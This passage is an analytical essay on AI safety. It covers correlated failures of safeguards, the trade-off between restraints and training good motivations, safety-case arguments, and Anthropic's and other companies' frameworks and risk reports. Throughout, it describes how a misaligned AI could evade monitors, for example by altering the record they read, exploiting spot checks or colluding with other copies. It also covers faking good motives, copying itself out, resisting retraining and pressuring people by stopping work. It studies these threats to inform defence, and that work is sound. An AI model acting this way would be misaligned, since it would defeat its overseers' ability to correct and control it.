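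In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation of a simple security system, and the results supported two of them. Common errors could make additional guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted some of the guards' effort and worsened the effect of common errors, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Overseers can avoid some shirking by using AI monitors and not telling them about each other, though monitors that run on the same model still share its blind spots.

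### What makes layers more independent

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common-cause failure into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several parts to that cause. For the pressure sensors, the solids are the root cause and the shared tap is the coupling factor. Engineers can filter out the solids or give each sensor its own tap. Separate taps also protect the other sensors if something else blocks one tap.

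Coupling factors, the shared features that can make several parts fail together, are often easy to overlook because they are convenient. Parts may have the same design, software, location or maintenance staff. AI safeguards may depend on the same underlying model or on one administrator's password. If three monitors read the same record of an agent's actions, an agent that can alter the record can deceive all three. Developers can prevent this by having each monitor collect its own information and by keeping the agent from changing any of the safeguards.

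Using different kinds of safeguard helps too. One may depend on how developers trained the AI, another on what information they withhold from it, and another on a person who has to approve payments. But Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid such variety because it makes systems more complex and maintenance errors more likely. They recommend simple designs partly because people are less likely to overlook a hidden connection in them.

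A less reliable safeguard can be the better one to add. Suppose the existing layer fails 10% of the time. Safeguard A fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing layer also fails. Safeguard B fails 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Both layers then fail 5% of the time with A but only 2% with B. Dung and Mai likewise argue that researchers should often prefer methods with unusual failure modes over methods that fail less often.

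Overseers can measure some of this dependence directly by collecting attacks that got past one layer and trying them on the next. If the next layer normally misses 10% of attacks and the layers fail independently, it should miss about 10 out of 100 of these. If it misses 60, and the first layer also misses 10% of attacks, both fail together about 6% of the time instead of 1%. Testing the whole system takes longer, because overseers need about 3,000 independent attempts without a single success to be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 1,000 gets through. Those attempts also have to come from attackers as capable as the AI they want to restrain, because a more capable AI may defeat layers that looked independent in every test.

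## Whether restraints and good motivations support or displace each other

Training an AI to have good motivations and restraining it tend to fail for different reasons, which is a good argument for doing both. But progress on one may change how valuable the other is. Economists call two goods complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, like left and right shoes, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable, like gas and electric heating. A company that has improved either restraints or motivations has more reason to pay for the other if the two are complements, and less if they are substitutes.

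### A simple model

A made-up model gives the simplest answer. Let *m* be the chance that an AI has bad motivations, and *f* the chance that restraints fail to stop it if it does. The chance of a disaster is then

risk = *m* × *f*.

If *m* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.5, the risk is 0.1, and halving *f* lowers it by 0.05. If better training had already cut *m* to 0.02, the risk would be 0.01, and halving *f* would lower it by only 0.005. The same is true in reverse, so each measure reduces risk by less as the other improves, which makes the two substitutes.

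If developers lower *m* by *x* and *f* by *y*, they reduce the product *mf* by *xf* + *ym* − *xy*. The term *xy* covers the cases where either improvement would have been enough without the other. If *m* starts at 0.2 and *f* at 0.5, halving either one reduces the product by 0.05, but halving both reduces it by 0.075 instead of 0.1.

If the best available methods can't push *m* or *f* below 0.03, developers still need both restraints and good motivations to get the risk under one in 1,000 (0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009). Halving either number halves the risk, so under this model developers should halve whichever is easier to halve. The model supports Yudkowsky's rule that niceness is the first line of defense only if *f* stays close to 1 whatever developers do. Proponents of the goals-not-restraints doctrine in effect claim that it does once an AI is far more capable than its overseers.

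The answer can change if *m* and *f* affect each other. Suppose the restraint is a monitor AI that developers trained with the same methods, so it also has a chance *m* of bad motivations, independently of the first AI. If a well-motivated monitor misses 10% of attacks and a badly motivated one misses 90%, then *f* = 0.1 + 0.8*m*.

| Chance of bad motivations | Risk without the monitor | Risk with the monitor | Reduction, in percentage points |
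|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73.8% | 16.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 25.0% | 25.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 5.2% | 14.8 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.8 |

While most AIs have bad motivations, improving them makes the monitor more valuable because it is more often honest, so restraints and motivations are complements. Once *m* drops below about 56%, they are substitutes again. If the monitor had bad motivations whenever the AI did, as might happen with copies of one model, it would miss 90% of attacks however far *m* fell.

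A restraint can also do harm if it makes bad motivations more likely. If *m* starts at 0.2 and *f* at 0.5, a measure that halves *f* increases the total risk if it also pushes *m* above 0.4.

### Motivations and options

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described how the two approaches could work together. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith separates influencing an AI's options from influencing its motivations. An AI's options depend on its capabilities and environment, according to his 2024 notes, *Option control*. Developers can therefore limit these options by not teaching an AI certain skills, tightening company security, or helping the rest of the world defend itself.

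In Carlsmith's account, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best option for going rogue to its best option for cooperating. This preference depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much the AI wants the power it would gain, how much it dislikes the necessary steps (such as lying), how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it is with cooperating.

Safety can rest on a mix of restraints and good motivations because several partial measures may together make an AI prefer cooperating to escaping. Suppose an AI values a successful escape at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 40. It has a 50% chance of escaping, so an attempt is worth 50 to it, and it tries. Better security cuts its chance to 45%. Better training makes it dislike deceiving people, which takes 3 off the value of any attempt. Better treatment raises the value of cooperating to 43. With all three changes,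 an attempt is worth 42 and cooperation 43, so the AI cooperates. Any one or two of these changes would not be enough, so in this example the measures are complements.

Carlsmith thought the main difficulty in restraining an advanced AI is that it may use strategies that people could not have thought of or would not recognize as they happened. Even if people think of a strategy, they may not be able to stop it. In one of his examples, a skilled robber who has to guard a painting realizes that there are far too many ways to steal it and that most look innocent until it is too late. Spot checks are weak if an attack needs only a few steps. If overseers check one action in 1,000 and an AI needs five unnoticed actions to escape, it succeeds 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵).

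Carlsmith still found restraints promising for AIs around the human level, because their strategies are more limited. Like Christiano, he hoped people could use such AIs for safety work while still able to contain them. He wrote that any plan that needs restraints to hold against a full superintelligence deserves a lot of skepticism.

Carlsmith advised developers to pursue both approaches as fully as possible. They should try to build an AI that would behave well even if it could easily seize power, and also surround it with restraints that would hold even if its motives were terrible. They can rely heavily on restraints at first, but only temporarily, and should use the work of the early, restrained AIs to develop a mature science of shaping motivation before anyone builds a superintelligence. Carlsmith thus agrees with the doctrine that safety must eventually come from an AI's goals, and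 with its critics that restraints can provide much of it at first.

In a November 2025 essay, Carlsmith argued that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Restraints can help by reducing the number of such inputs. For example, if an AI never gets access to a weapons laboratory, its developers don't have to establish how it would behave in one.

### How each can help the other

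Restraints let developers study an AI whose motivations may be bad. Suppose an AI claims that it only wants to help its users. Carlsmith suggested letting it use a computing environment however it likes, with a promise not to punish or retrain it for revealing other aims. If it starts strange projects of its own, its developers have learned something they couldn't have learned by questioning it. The experiment would be reckless if the environment weren't isolated.

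Overseers can test restraints safely in a similar way. If an AI would need five steps to copy itself out of the company, a team of attackers can try each step separately, so that no single success lets the AI escape.

A restraint that catches an AI misbehaving also exposes a fault in its training. Developers can then look for the cause and compare new versions with the old one, which they can't do if the first sign of the fault is a disaster. Restraints also give developers more time for this work, and a restrained AI can do some of it.

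Better motivations also improve restraints. Carlsmith distinguishes trusted overseers, which people can assume are not plotting against them, from untrusted ones, such as another copy of the AI under supervision. Very weak AIs can be trusted in this sense because they couldn't plot effectively, but they also miss more. He thought that restraining a superintelligence would require superhuman help, and that relying on untrusted AIs for it would be "extremely dicey" because they might collude in ways that only another superhuman AI could detect. The overseers therefore need the right motivations before restraints on the strongest AIs can work.

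A well-motivated AI can also point out weaknesses in its own restraints, which an AI that hoped to escape would keep to itself.

### How one can crowd out the other

Restraints and work on motivation compete for researchers and computing power. Carlsmith thought that once trusted AIs do the monitoring, how much they can check, and how quickly, will depend mostly on the computing power developers give them. Developers could use the same chips to investigate how training has affected a model's motives. This competition doesn't show which of the two should get additional funding, and a discovery in one can still reduce the resources the other needs.

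Restraints can also hide bad motivations. Suppose a well-motivated AI behaves well in every test, while a hostile AI under tight monitoring behaves well in 99% of tests because it expects to get caught. Ten clean tests then raise the odds that the AI is well-motivated by a factor of only about 1.1 (1/0.99¹⁰). If the hostile AI thought nobody was watching and behaved well in only 70% of tests, ten clean tests would raise the odds by a factor of about 35. (Both figures assume that the hostile AI decides afresh each time. A patient one might behave well in every test.) A company that treats a clean record under tight monitoring as proof of good motives may therefore relax too early.

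If developers train a model on a monitor's verdicts, the model may learn to satisfy the monitor without learning to behave well.

Overseers may test an AI by staging a fake chance to escape or feeding it false information. Carlsmith pointed out that an AI used to such deception has little reason to believe a sincere offer, such as amnesty if it admits to hiding its aims. He suggested that developers set up a special channel for real offers and never lie through it.

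### The climb to Armageddon

A more radical objection is that safeguards can make the eventual disaster worse. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne described a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk would improve her grip, so she would fall from higher up and perhaps die instead of breaking a few bones. Anyone who is sure she will fall should refuse to give it to her.

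Cappelen and colleagues applied this to AI with four premises.

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

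Cappelen and colleagues presented an argument that people should not provide AI safety measures. They framed it as a puzzle for anyone who finds that conclusion absurd, and considered three kinds of reply.

*Optimism* rejects the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubted this for three reasons. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can get. Safety also has to be nearly perfect, and each improvement is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI strengthened defense and attack equally, the balance between them would fluctuate, and a single swing toward attack at a late stage would be catastrophic.

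*Mitigation* means accepting that AI will fail and trying to limit the damage. Critics of mitigation answered that it has the same weaknesses as prevention, and that some harm, such as death, is irreversible. Mitigation might also spread failures out over time, which could raise the average damage if damage grows quickly. Suppose damage doubles with each generation of AI, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. A failure sure to happen in the third generation does 4 units of damage. A failure equally likely to happen in the first or the fifth does 8.5 on average, although the average date is the same.

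*Holism* is the objection that more matters than the first failure. People might learn from it, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the disaster. Or disaster may be coming anyway, and then people should at least prevent smaller harms on the way. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack bigger. Cappelen and colleagues classified holism as an attack on the third premise, though this example attacks the second. They replied that nobody can be sure of an AI Armageddon, and that AI that seems safe might attract money and bring Armageddon sooner. They also thought that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too.

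The first premise is the most important to test. In another made-up model, damage again doubles with each generation, and each generation has the same chance of failing if no earlier one has. The danger ends after five generations, because people have learned to give AI good motivations or have agreed to stop.

| Chance that each generation fails | Chance of any failure | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
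| 90% | almost 100% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 97% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 76% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 41% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.3 |

Mediocre safeguards increase the expected damage here, as Cappelen and colleagues argued. Cutting the failure rate from 90% to 25% triples it, because AI lasts longer before failing and is more powerful when it does. But cutting the rate to 1% greatly reduces the expected damage, because AI usually never fails. If fallible people and devices kept the rate from dropping below 10%, safeguards would still double the expected damage.

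The result depends heavily on the danger ending. If the danger continued forever and damage kept doubling, the expected damage would be infinite at any failure rate of 50% or less. Bostrom expressed the same worry when he remarked of a confined superintelligence that "sooner or later, it will out". Restraints alone might then be useless. They are worth much more if people use the extra time to solve the problem of motivation, or at least to stop AI from becoming more powerful.

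As it stands, the argument doesn't favor the goals-not-restraints doctrine, because it applies to any safety measure that postpones failure, including training that keeps an AI well-behaved until it is very powerful. A defender of the doctrine would have to show that good motivations can last indefinitely and restraints can't.

Cappelen and colleagues also conceded that if the climber had handles fixed to the rock, she would be less likely to fall, and could grab one to slow herself if she did. She might fall from higher up and still be hurt less. This helps the case for restraints, because many of them resemble these handles. An AI that can reach only one company's test files is less likely to cause a disaster, and does less damage if it turns hostile. The comparison fails if the AI's owners respond to the added safety by giving it more access.

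### When restraint creates conflict

Restraint might also give an AI a reason to fight its overseers. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) used game theory to study this possibility in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They focused on "moderate-power" AIs, which are roughly human-level, give or take a wide margin. People can reliably control weaker AIs no matter how much their interests conflict, and much stronger ones could reliably overpower humanity.

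In their model, people and AIs with different goals each choose whether to attack or ignore the other side. Attacks by people include shutting an AI down, retraining it and completely controlling it, because each of these stops the AI from pursuing its goals. The payoffs are only illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
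| People ignore AIs | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein thought present law would lead people and AIs into a prisoner's dilemma, because an AI is its owner's property and the state would help the owner shut it down. People do better by attacking whatever the AIs do, because they get 1,000 instead of 0 if the AIs attack and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs don't. The AIs face the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

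Salib and Goldstein thought that threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because the AIs already expect to lose everything. They thought a right not to be shut down would do little either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew stronger, and it would help AIs only at the expense of people.

Salib and Goldstein proposed instead that AIs be given the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. An AI might trade a cancer cure for computing time to use as it likes. If the prospect of trade raised the value of peace for each side from 3,000 to, say, 6,000, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, which would yield only 5,000. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack, so each would also need some reason to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledged that these rights would not solve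 every problem.

The argument depends on payoffs nobody can measure, and Salib and Goldstein accepted that other games might describe the situation. *Takeaways from the Eleos Conference on AI Consciousness and Welfare* raises another objection, that AIs must have a reason to keep people alive and see some value in trading with them. In reply to a similar worry, Salib and Goldstein argued that people could remain useful trading partners even if AIs were better at every task, because AIs might have more valuable things to do.

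Their definition of an attack also counts against the doctrine. Retraining is one of the main ways to give an existing AI better goals, so a misaligned AI has as much reason to resist retraining as confinement. But many ordinary restraints are much milder than total control. For example, a monitor that checks an AI's code before release leaves the AI free to do most things.

Restraints are most likely to backfire when they are harsh but only partly effective. A hostile AI waits as long as its chance of success is below *w*, the value to it of carrying on quietly, on a scale where success is worth 1. Suppose its chance is 40% and *w* is 0.5, so it waits. Harsh new restrictions then cut its chance to 20% but also lower *w* to 0.1, so it tries. It would have kept waiting if the restrictions had cut its chance to 5%, or if they had been mild enough to leave *w* at 0.5.

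In 2025, Long, Sebo and Sims raised the concern that AI safety may conflict with the welfare of AIs. As *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) summarizes the problem, many practices that safety researchers recommend, such as deceiving a model about its situation to test it, would be ethically fraught if models had interests. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that both restrictions on behavior and reinforcement learning could harm near-future AIs. Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods of shaping motivation, so choosing training over restraint wouldn't avoid the conflict.

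*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that welfare matters to safety as well as to ethics, because states that work like distress or contentment would influence what an AI does, whether or not it is conscious. *Understand, align, cooperate* acknowledges real tensions between protecting people and protecting AIs, but rejects the idea that we must choose between them, because many of the best measures do both. A comment on *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* reports the researcher Carl Shulman's view that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. This may be true, but it gives a particular AI little reason to accept its own restraints.

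Carlsmith preferred to make cooperation more attractive to AIs rather than punish them. He considered punishment dangerous on both moral and practical grounds. For example, developers might reward an AI with limited use of a secure computer cluster or a say in what happens to future copies of it. They wouldn't need to know exactly what the AI wants, because computing power is useful for many purposes. A legal protection for every AI could also encourage cooperation, even if it didn't specifically reward good behavior, because AIs would probably lose it if they overthrew the legal order.

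Such rewards have limits. An AI strong enough to take what it wants doesn't need to be offered it, and one that wants as many resources as possible may want more than developers can reasonably give. Promises about the distant future are hard to keep and hard to believe. Giving an AI extra computing power or freedom can also weaken its restraints, so developers should prefer rewards that don't make escape easier. They could store retired models securely instead of deleting them, and promise to reward the ones that cooperated, after people have come to understand the models' motives better. This would add little security risk, and a model that believed the promise would have less reason to resist being replaced.

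## How company safety frameworks and safety cases argue

A developer that both trains an AI to behave well and restrains it still has to decide whether the two together are enough. Six British industries make such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should likewise be able to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe the debate about how to write such explanations for AI as still "nascent".

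Most leading companies have also published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to the capabilities of their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with one. A framework sets out when a company must act and what it must show, and a safety case or risk report gives the supporting argument. These documents therefore show how much developers rely on an AI's weakness, its restraints and its motivations.

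### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. They asked how someone might establish that a robber won't steal a diamond.

- *Inability.* The robber is an infant who can't walk yet. Similarly, an AI may be too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with nobody watching it.
- *Control.* The robber is in jail. The AI could cause a catastrophe if it were free, but its safeguards prevent this.
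- *Trustworthiness.* The robber doesn't steal. The AI could do great harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- *Deference.* The head of a security company vouches for the diamond. Credible AI advisers judge that the AI is safe, and people accept their judgment.

Control arguments are about restraints, and trustworthiness arguments are about motivations. Deference arguments rely on other AIs to judge whether a system is safe. Those AIs must be competent and honest, so deference arguments also depend on trustworthiness.

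To make an inability argument, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) lists the ways an AI could cause a catastrophe. Testing these directly would be dangerous, so the team designs safer proxy tasks. For example, an AI that can't find a login flaw even when given all the relevant information probably can't break into its developer's servers. The developer also trains the AI on human demonstrations of each task, in case it has a skill that ordinary questions don't reveal. Clymer and colleagues also want the AI to fail by a wide margin, because users may later connect it to software that makes it more capable. An AI that fails even much easier versions of a task is more reassuring than one that narrowly fails the task itself.

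Trustworthiness is harder to establish because the AI has to behave well where it could do harm, and developers can't test every such situation. A rare input may set off behavior that no test revealed. An AI may also change between testing and ordinary use. One that has learned to please its graders may deceive them once they can no longer judge its work, and one that runs for months may drift from its original aims. The hardest case is an AI that fakes good motives while it waits for an opportunity. Clymer and colleagues thought developers might rule out faking directly, or find out what the AI believes about the effects of its actions. They expected both to need fundamental research, and in 2024 nobody had definitively located a language model's beliefs.

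They rated each argument by how soon developers could use it, how much confidence it could give, and how well it would work for more capable AIs.

| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability, from capability tests | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Control | Moderate to strong | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Trustworthiness, because the AI isn't faking | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
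| Trustworthiness, from the AI's own beliefs | Moderate | Varies | Strong |
| Deference to truthful advisers | Moderate | Varies | Strong |

An argument has moderate scalability if it would work for AIs able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy. It has strong scalability if it would work for AIs that are collectively superhuman and whose output people can't reliably evaluate. These ratings are expert guesses. No argument on the full list of sixteen got the top rating in all three respects.

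### How an argument from safeguards works

In a control argument, Clymer and colleagues assume that some of the AIs and users involved want to cause a catastrophe and pursue the best strategy available to them. The developer then has to show that these AIs and users would fail. This works whether or not the AI is hostile, so developers can use the argument even if nobody understands the AI's goals.

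The argument depends instead on developers keeping thieves from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained network, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. It also depends on the red team being about as good as the AI at finding ways around those safeguards, since otherwise the team's failure to find one is weak evidence that the AI can't.

Many control arguments also need a premise about motivations. Clymer and colleagues give an example in which a monitor AI checks everything an agent does, and the developer assumes the monitor is reliable. They point out that this assumption needs its own trustworthiness argument. The case for restraining one AI may therefore depend on the motivations of another, as with Carlsmith's trusted overseers.

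The argument also has to allow for repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 49% chance of being caught, and otherwise comes to nothing. If the developer ignored every warning, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. If it instead withdraws its AIs after the first attempt it catches, the chance that one succeeds before then is

P(success) / (P(success) + P(caught)) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.49) = 2%.

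An AI might learn from failed attempts that go unnoticed, so Clymer and colleagues suggest letting it practice before the developer measures its chances. If practice raised its chance of success on each attempt to 5% and cut the chance of detection to 30%, it would have about a 14% chance of succeeding before it was caught. The low figures also assume that the developer withdraws its AIs after catching an attempt. Repairing the fault and carrying on costs the developer less but leaves more opportunities for another attempt.

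A sound argument that one supervised AI is safe doesn't show that thousands of them would be safe together. Many AIs might attack at once, before anyone has time to tighten the safeguards. AIs that ran hospitals and power grids could also threaten to stop work unless people helped them escape.

### Why reliance should shift as AI improves

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on arguments from inability at first, then from control, then from trustworthiness, and eventually from deference. Inability arguments stop working early because useful skills can also be dangerous. An AI able to do half of an economy's cognitive work could probably also earn enough money online to keep copies of itself running.

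Control arguments should last longer, but Clymer and colleagues doubted they would hold for AIs with superhuman output. Such an AI might devise an escape plan the red team had never considered, and its monitors would have to check work that people can't easily evaluate.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) sets a lower limit on how capable an AI can be before control arguments about manipulation weaken. These arguments depend on the assumption that the red team's attempts are at least as good as anything the AI would do. The paper says this assumption is hard to justify once the AI is comparable to human experts, and that safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems will have to rely on trustworthiness. If that is right, control arguments about manipulation start to weaken at roughly the human level, where critics of the goals-not-restraints doctrine think restraints are most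 useful.

Clymer and colleagues were more hopeful because a red team knows the safeguards, can repeat its attacks freely and can use AI help. The AI may also be unable to spend much of its computing power planning an escape. Both views may be right about different dangers. Developers can repair a software flaw that a red team finds, but they can't repair a tendency to believe persuasive arguments the same way.

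Anthropic's recent documents fit the predicted shift. Its policy required a written case about the risks of misaligned goals for any model above a threshold of skill at AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. It had therefore promised to write a report on sabotage risk for each clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

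The company had practiced on earlier models. In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible, and METR independently reviewed their work. Anthropic (2025) stated in the report that its policy did not yet depend on the result.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again called the risk "very low but not negligible". It cited its experience with earlier models, tests of the new model's alignment, and the model's inability to undermine those tests. The argument no longer required the model to be too weak to do harm, but it still required the model to be too weak to fool the people checking its motivations.

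### What the companies have committed themselves to

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two lines of defense against a misaligned AI. The first is to train the model to have the right motivations. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, to limit the harm if that training fails. Yudkowsky also put goals before restraints, but his omnipotence test required a design to stay safe even if the AI suddenly gained unlimited power. DeepMind writes that its approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems".

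The reason is what DeepMind calls the approximate continuity assumption, that general AI capability will not make large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go in. Developers can then test their methods and find mistaken assumptions as AI improves. Like Christiano's slow takeoff, the assumption allows very fast progress per year, so developers might have little time to repair each weakness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also warns that developers need foresight, and that less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins.

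Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets out when the company has to act by identifying capability levels that could bring severe risks without further safeguards. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that this version strengthened security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and merged misalignment risks with those from automated AI research. The review judges the update an improvement but finds the new governance section thin, because the framework still relies on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

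OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two main levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices, which are still based on the Preparedness Framework, meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In some cases the new document also covers models that only OpenAI uses, because such a model might get around its overseers before any customer has access to it.

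Anthropic published the first framework of this type in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This commitment resembles the nuclear industry's rule against running a plant while a level of protection is missing.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. The latest version on record, *Responsible Scaling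 Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

Reviewers disagreed about the rewrite. GovAI concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep, but that the overall effect depends on what Anthropic does next and how its competitors react. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had based important decisions on, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. A risk report can be accurate under either kind of policy, but unless the policy fixes how the company must respond to a bad finding, readers can't tell in advance what the company will do.

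### Eight premises in one risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the most detailed arguments of this kind that any company has published. It is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, "Model 2", that Anthropic used only internally. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) reconstructs the part about misalignment.

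Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The model might deliberately do poor safety research or sabotage particular studies. It might hide faults in code or training data to help later models. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed on the company's own. It might also sabotage research at other AI companies or distort government decisions. Anthropic had already listed pathways through other developers and governments in its February report.

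The August report then separates misalignment that Anthropic already knows about from two kinds that it may have missed. Pervasive misalignment appears in a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment only in particular ones. In simplified form, the risk from each kind is

chance that it exists × harm if nobody stops it × chance that nobody stops it.

Anthropic supports its estimates with eight claims, which the table lists in their original order. The labels in the third column are an interpretation and don't come from Anthropic.

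| | Claim | Mainly about | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight | Inability | A clean record is weak evidence, so most of the other claims lose support |
| 2 | The misalignment already observed would do little harm | Motivations | Faults that certainly exist are dangerous, and only safeguards hold them back |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Motivations | Safety depends on claim 6, where Anthropic is least confident |
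| 4 | Unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment would do little expected harm | Motivations and inability | Safety depends on safeguards working in the situations that trigger it |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Restraints | Safety depends on these faults being mild or rare |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from pervasive misalignment | Restraints | Safety depends on pervasive misalignment not existing |
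| 7 | The eight pathways cover the important dangers | Completeness of the list | A catastrophe could happen in a way the other estimates leave out |
| 8 | Nobody is likely to make a model misaligned on purpose and succeed | Restraints on people, and their motives | Evidence about accidental misalignment gives little protection |

Claim 1 is the most important. Anthropic's evidence about motivations is largely that it has looked for severe misalignment and not found any. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new model has a 2% chance of pervasive misalignment before anyone tests it. If tests would expose the misalignment 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If the model is good at hiding it and tests would expose it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 1.6%.

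A model that can fool its testers can probably fool its monitors too. If safeguards would fail half the time against the first model and 90% of the time against the second, the chance of pervasive misalignment that nobody stops is about 0.05% for the first and 1.4% for the second, or 28 times as high. Skill at deception can therefore cause both the evidence about a model's motivations and the restraints on it to fail.

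Claims 3 and 4 also rely on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and Model 2 much like their predecessors, in which it had seen no severe pervasive misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Such comparisons save a lot of work, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the later ones.

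Claim 5 covers harm that people can still reverse, and the argument for it has four steps. A misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of its attempts would be monitored, the monitors would notice at least one, and Anthropic would then stop the model. Suppose half the attempts are monitored and monitors notice a fifth of those, so each attempt has a 10% chance of detection. The chance of noticing at least one is about 96% after 30 attempts but only 10% after one. The argument is therefore strong for a careless model that makes many small attempts, but weak for a patient model that needs only one opportunity. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably prevent irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company.

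*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* criticizes the defense of Claim 7 as little more than a statement that Anthropic tried its best to think of dangers. Yudkowsky's argument about unlisted escape routes applies directly to this defense. But in the worst case, pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies more on motivations than on restraints. It considers this case very unlikely but is only somewhat confident of containing it, so its reassurance comes mostly from Claim 3.

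### When the premises fail in practice

Recent incidents have weakened some of the premises. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the August report because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also made Anthropic less confident that models would become severely misaligned only through deliberate training. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of another incident, which involved its own Mythos 5. The company didn't plan to release Model 2, but withholding it addresses only part of the danger, because most of the eight pathways can begin with a model that only Anthropic's employees use.

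A company can also fail to notice that a restraint is missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons had been off for contractors for eleven months. The failure concerned human misuse rather than a misaligned AI, but it matters for both because every control argument assumes that the safeguards it describes are running.

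Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with disclosing its failures and listed several more. It had run unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources, which Claim 5 can't cover because nobody would have seen an attempt. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable. That would make hidden plans harder to find and weaken Claim 1. In one run, it had trained directly on misaligned behavior, which bears on the claims about motivations.

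Testing of the restraints has also been incomplete. In a correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. A strong component helps, but an AI could still bypass it.

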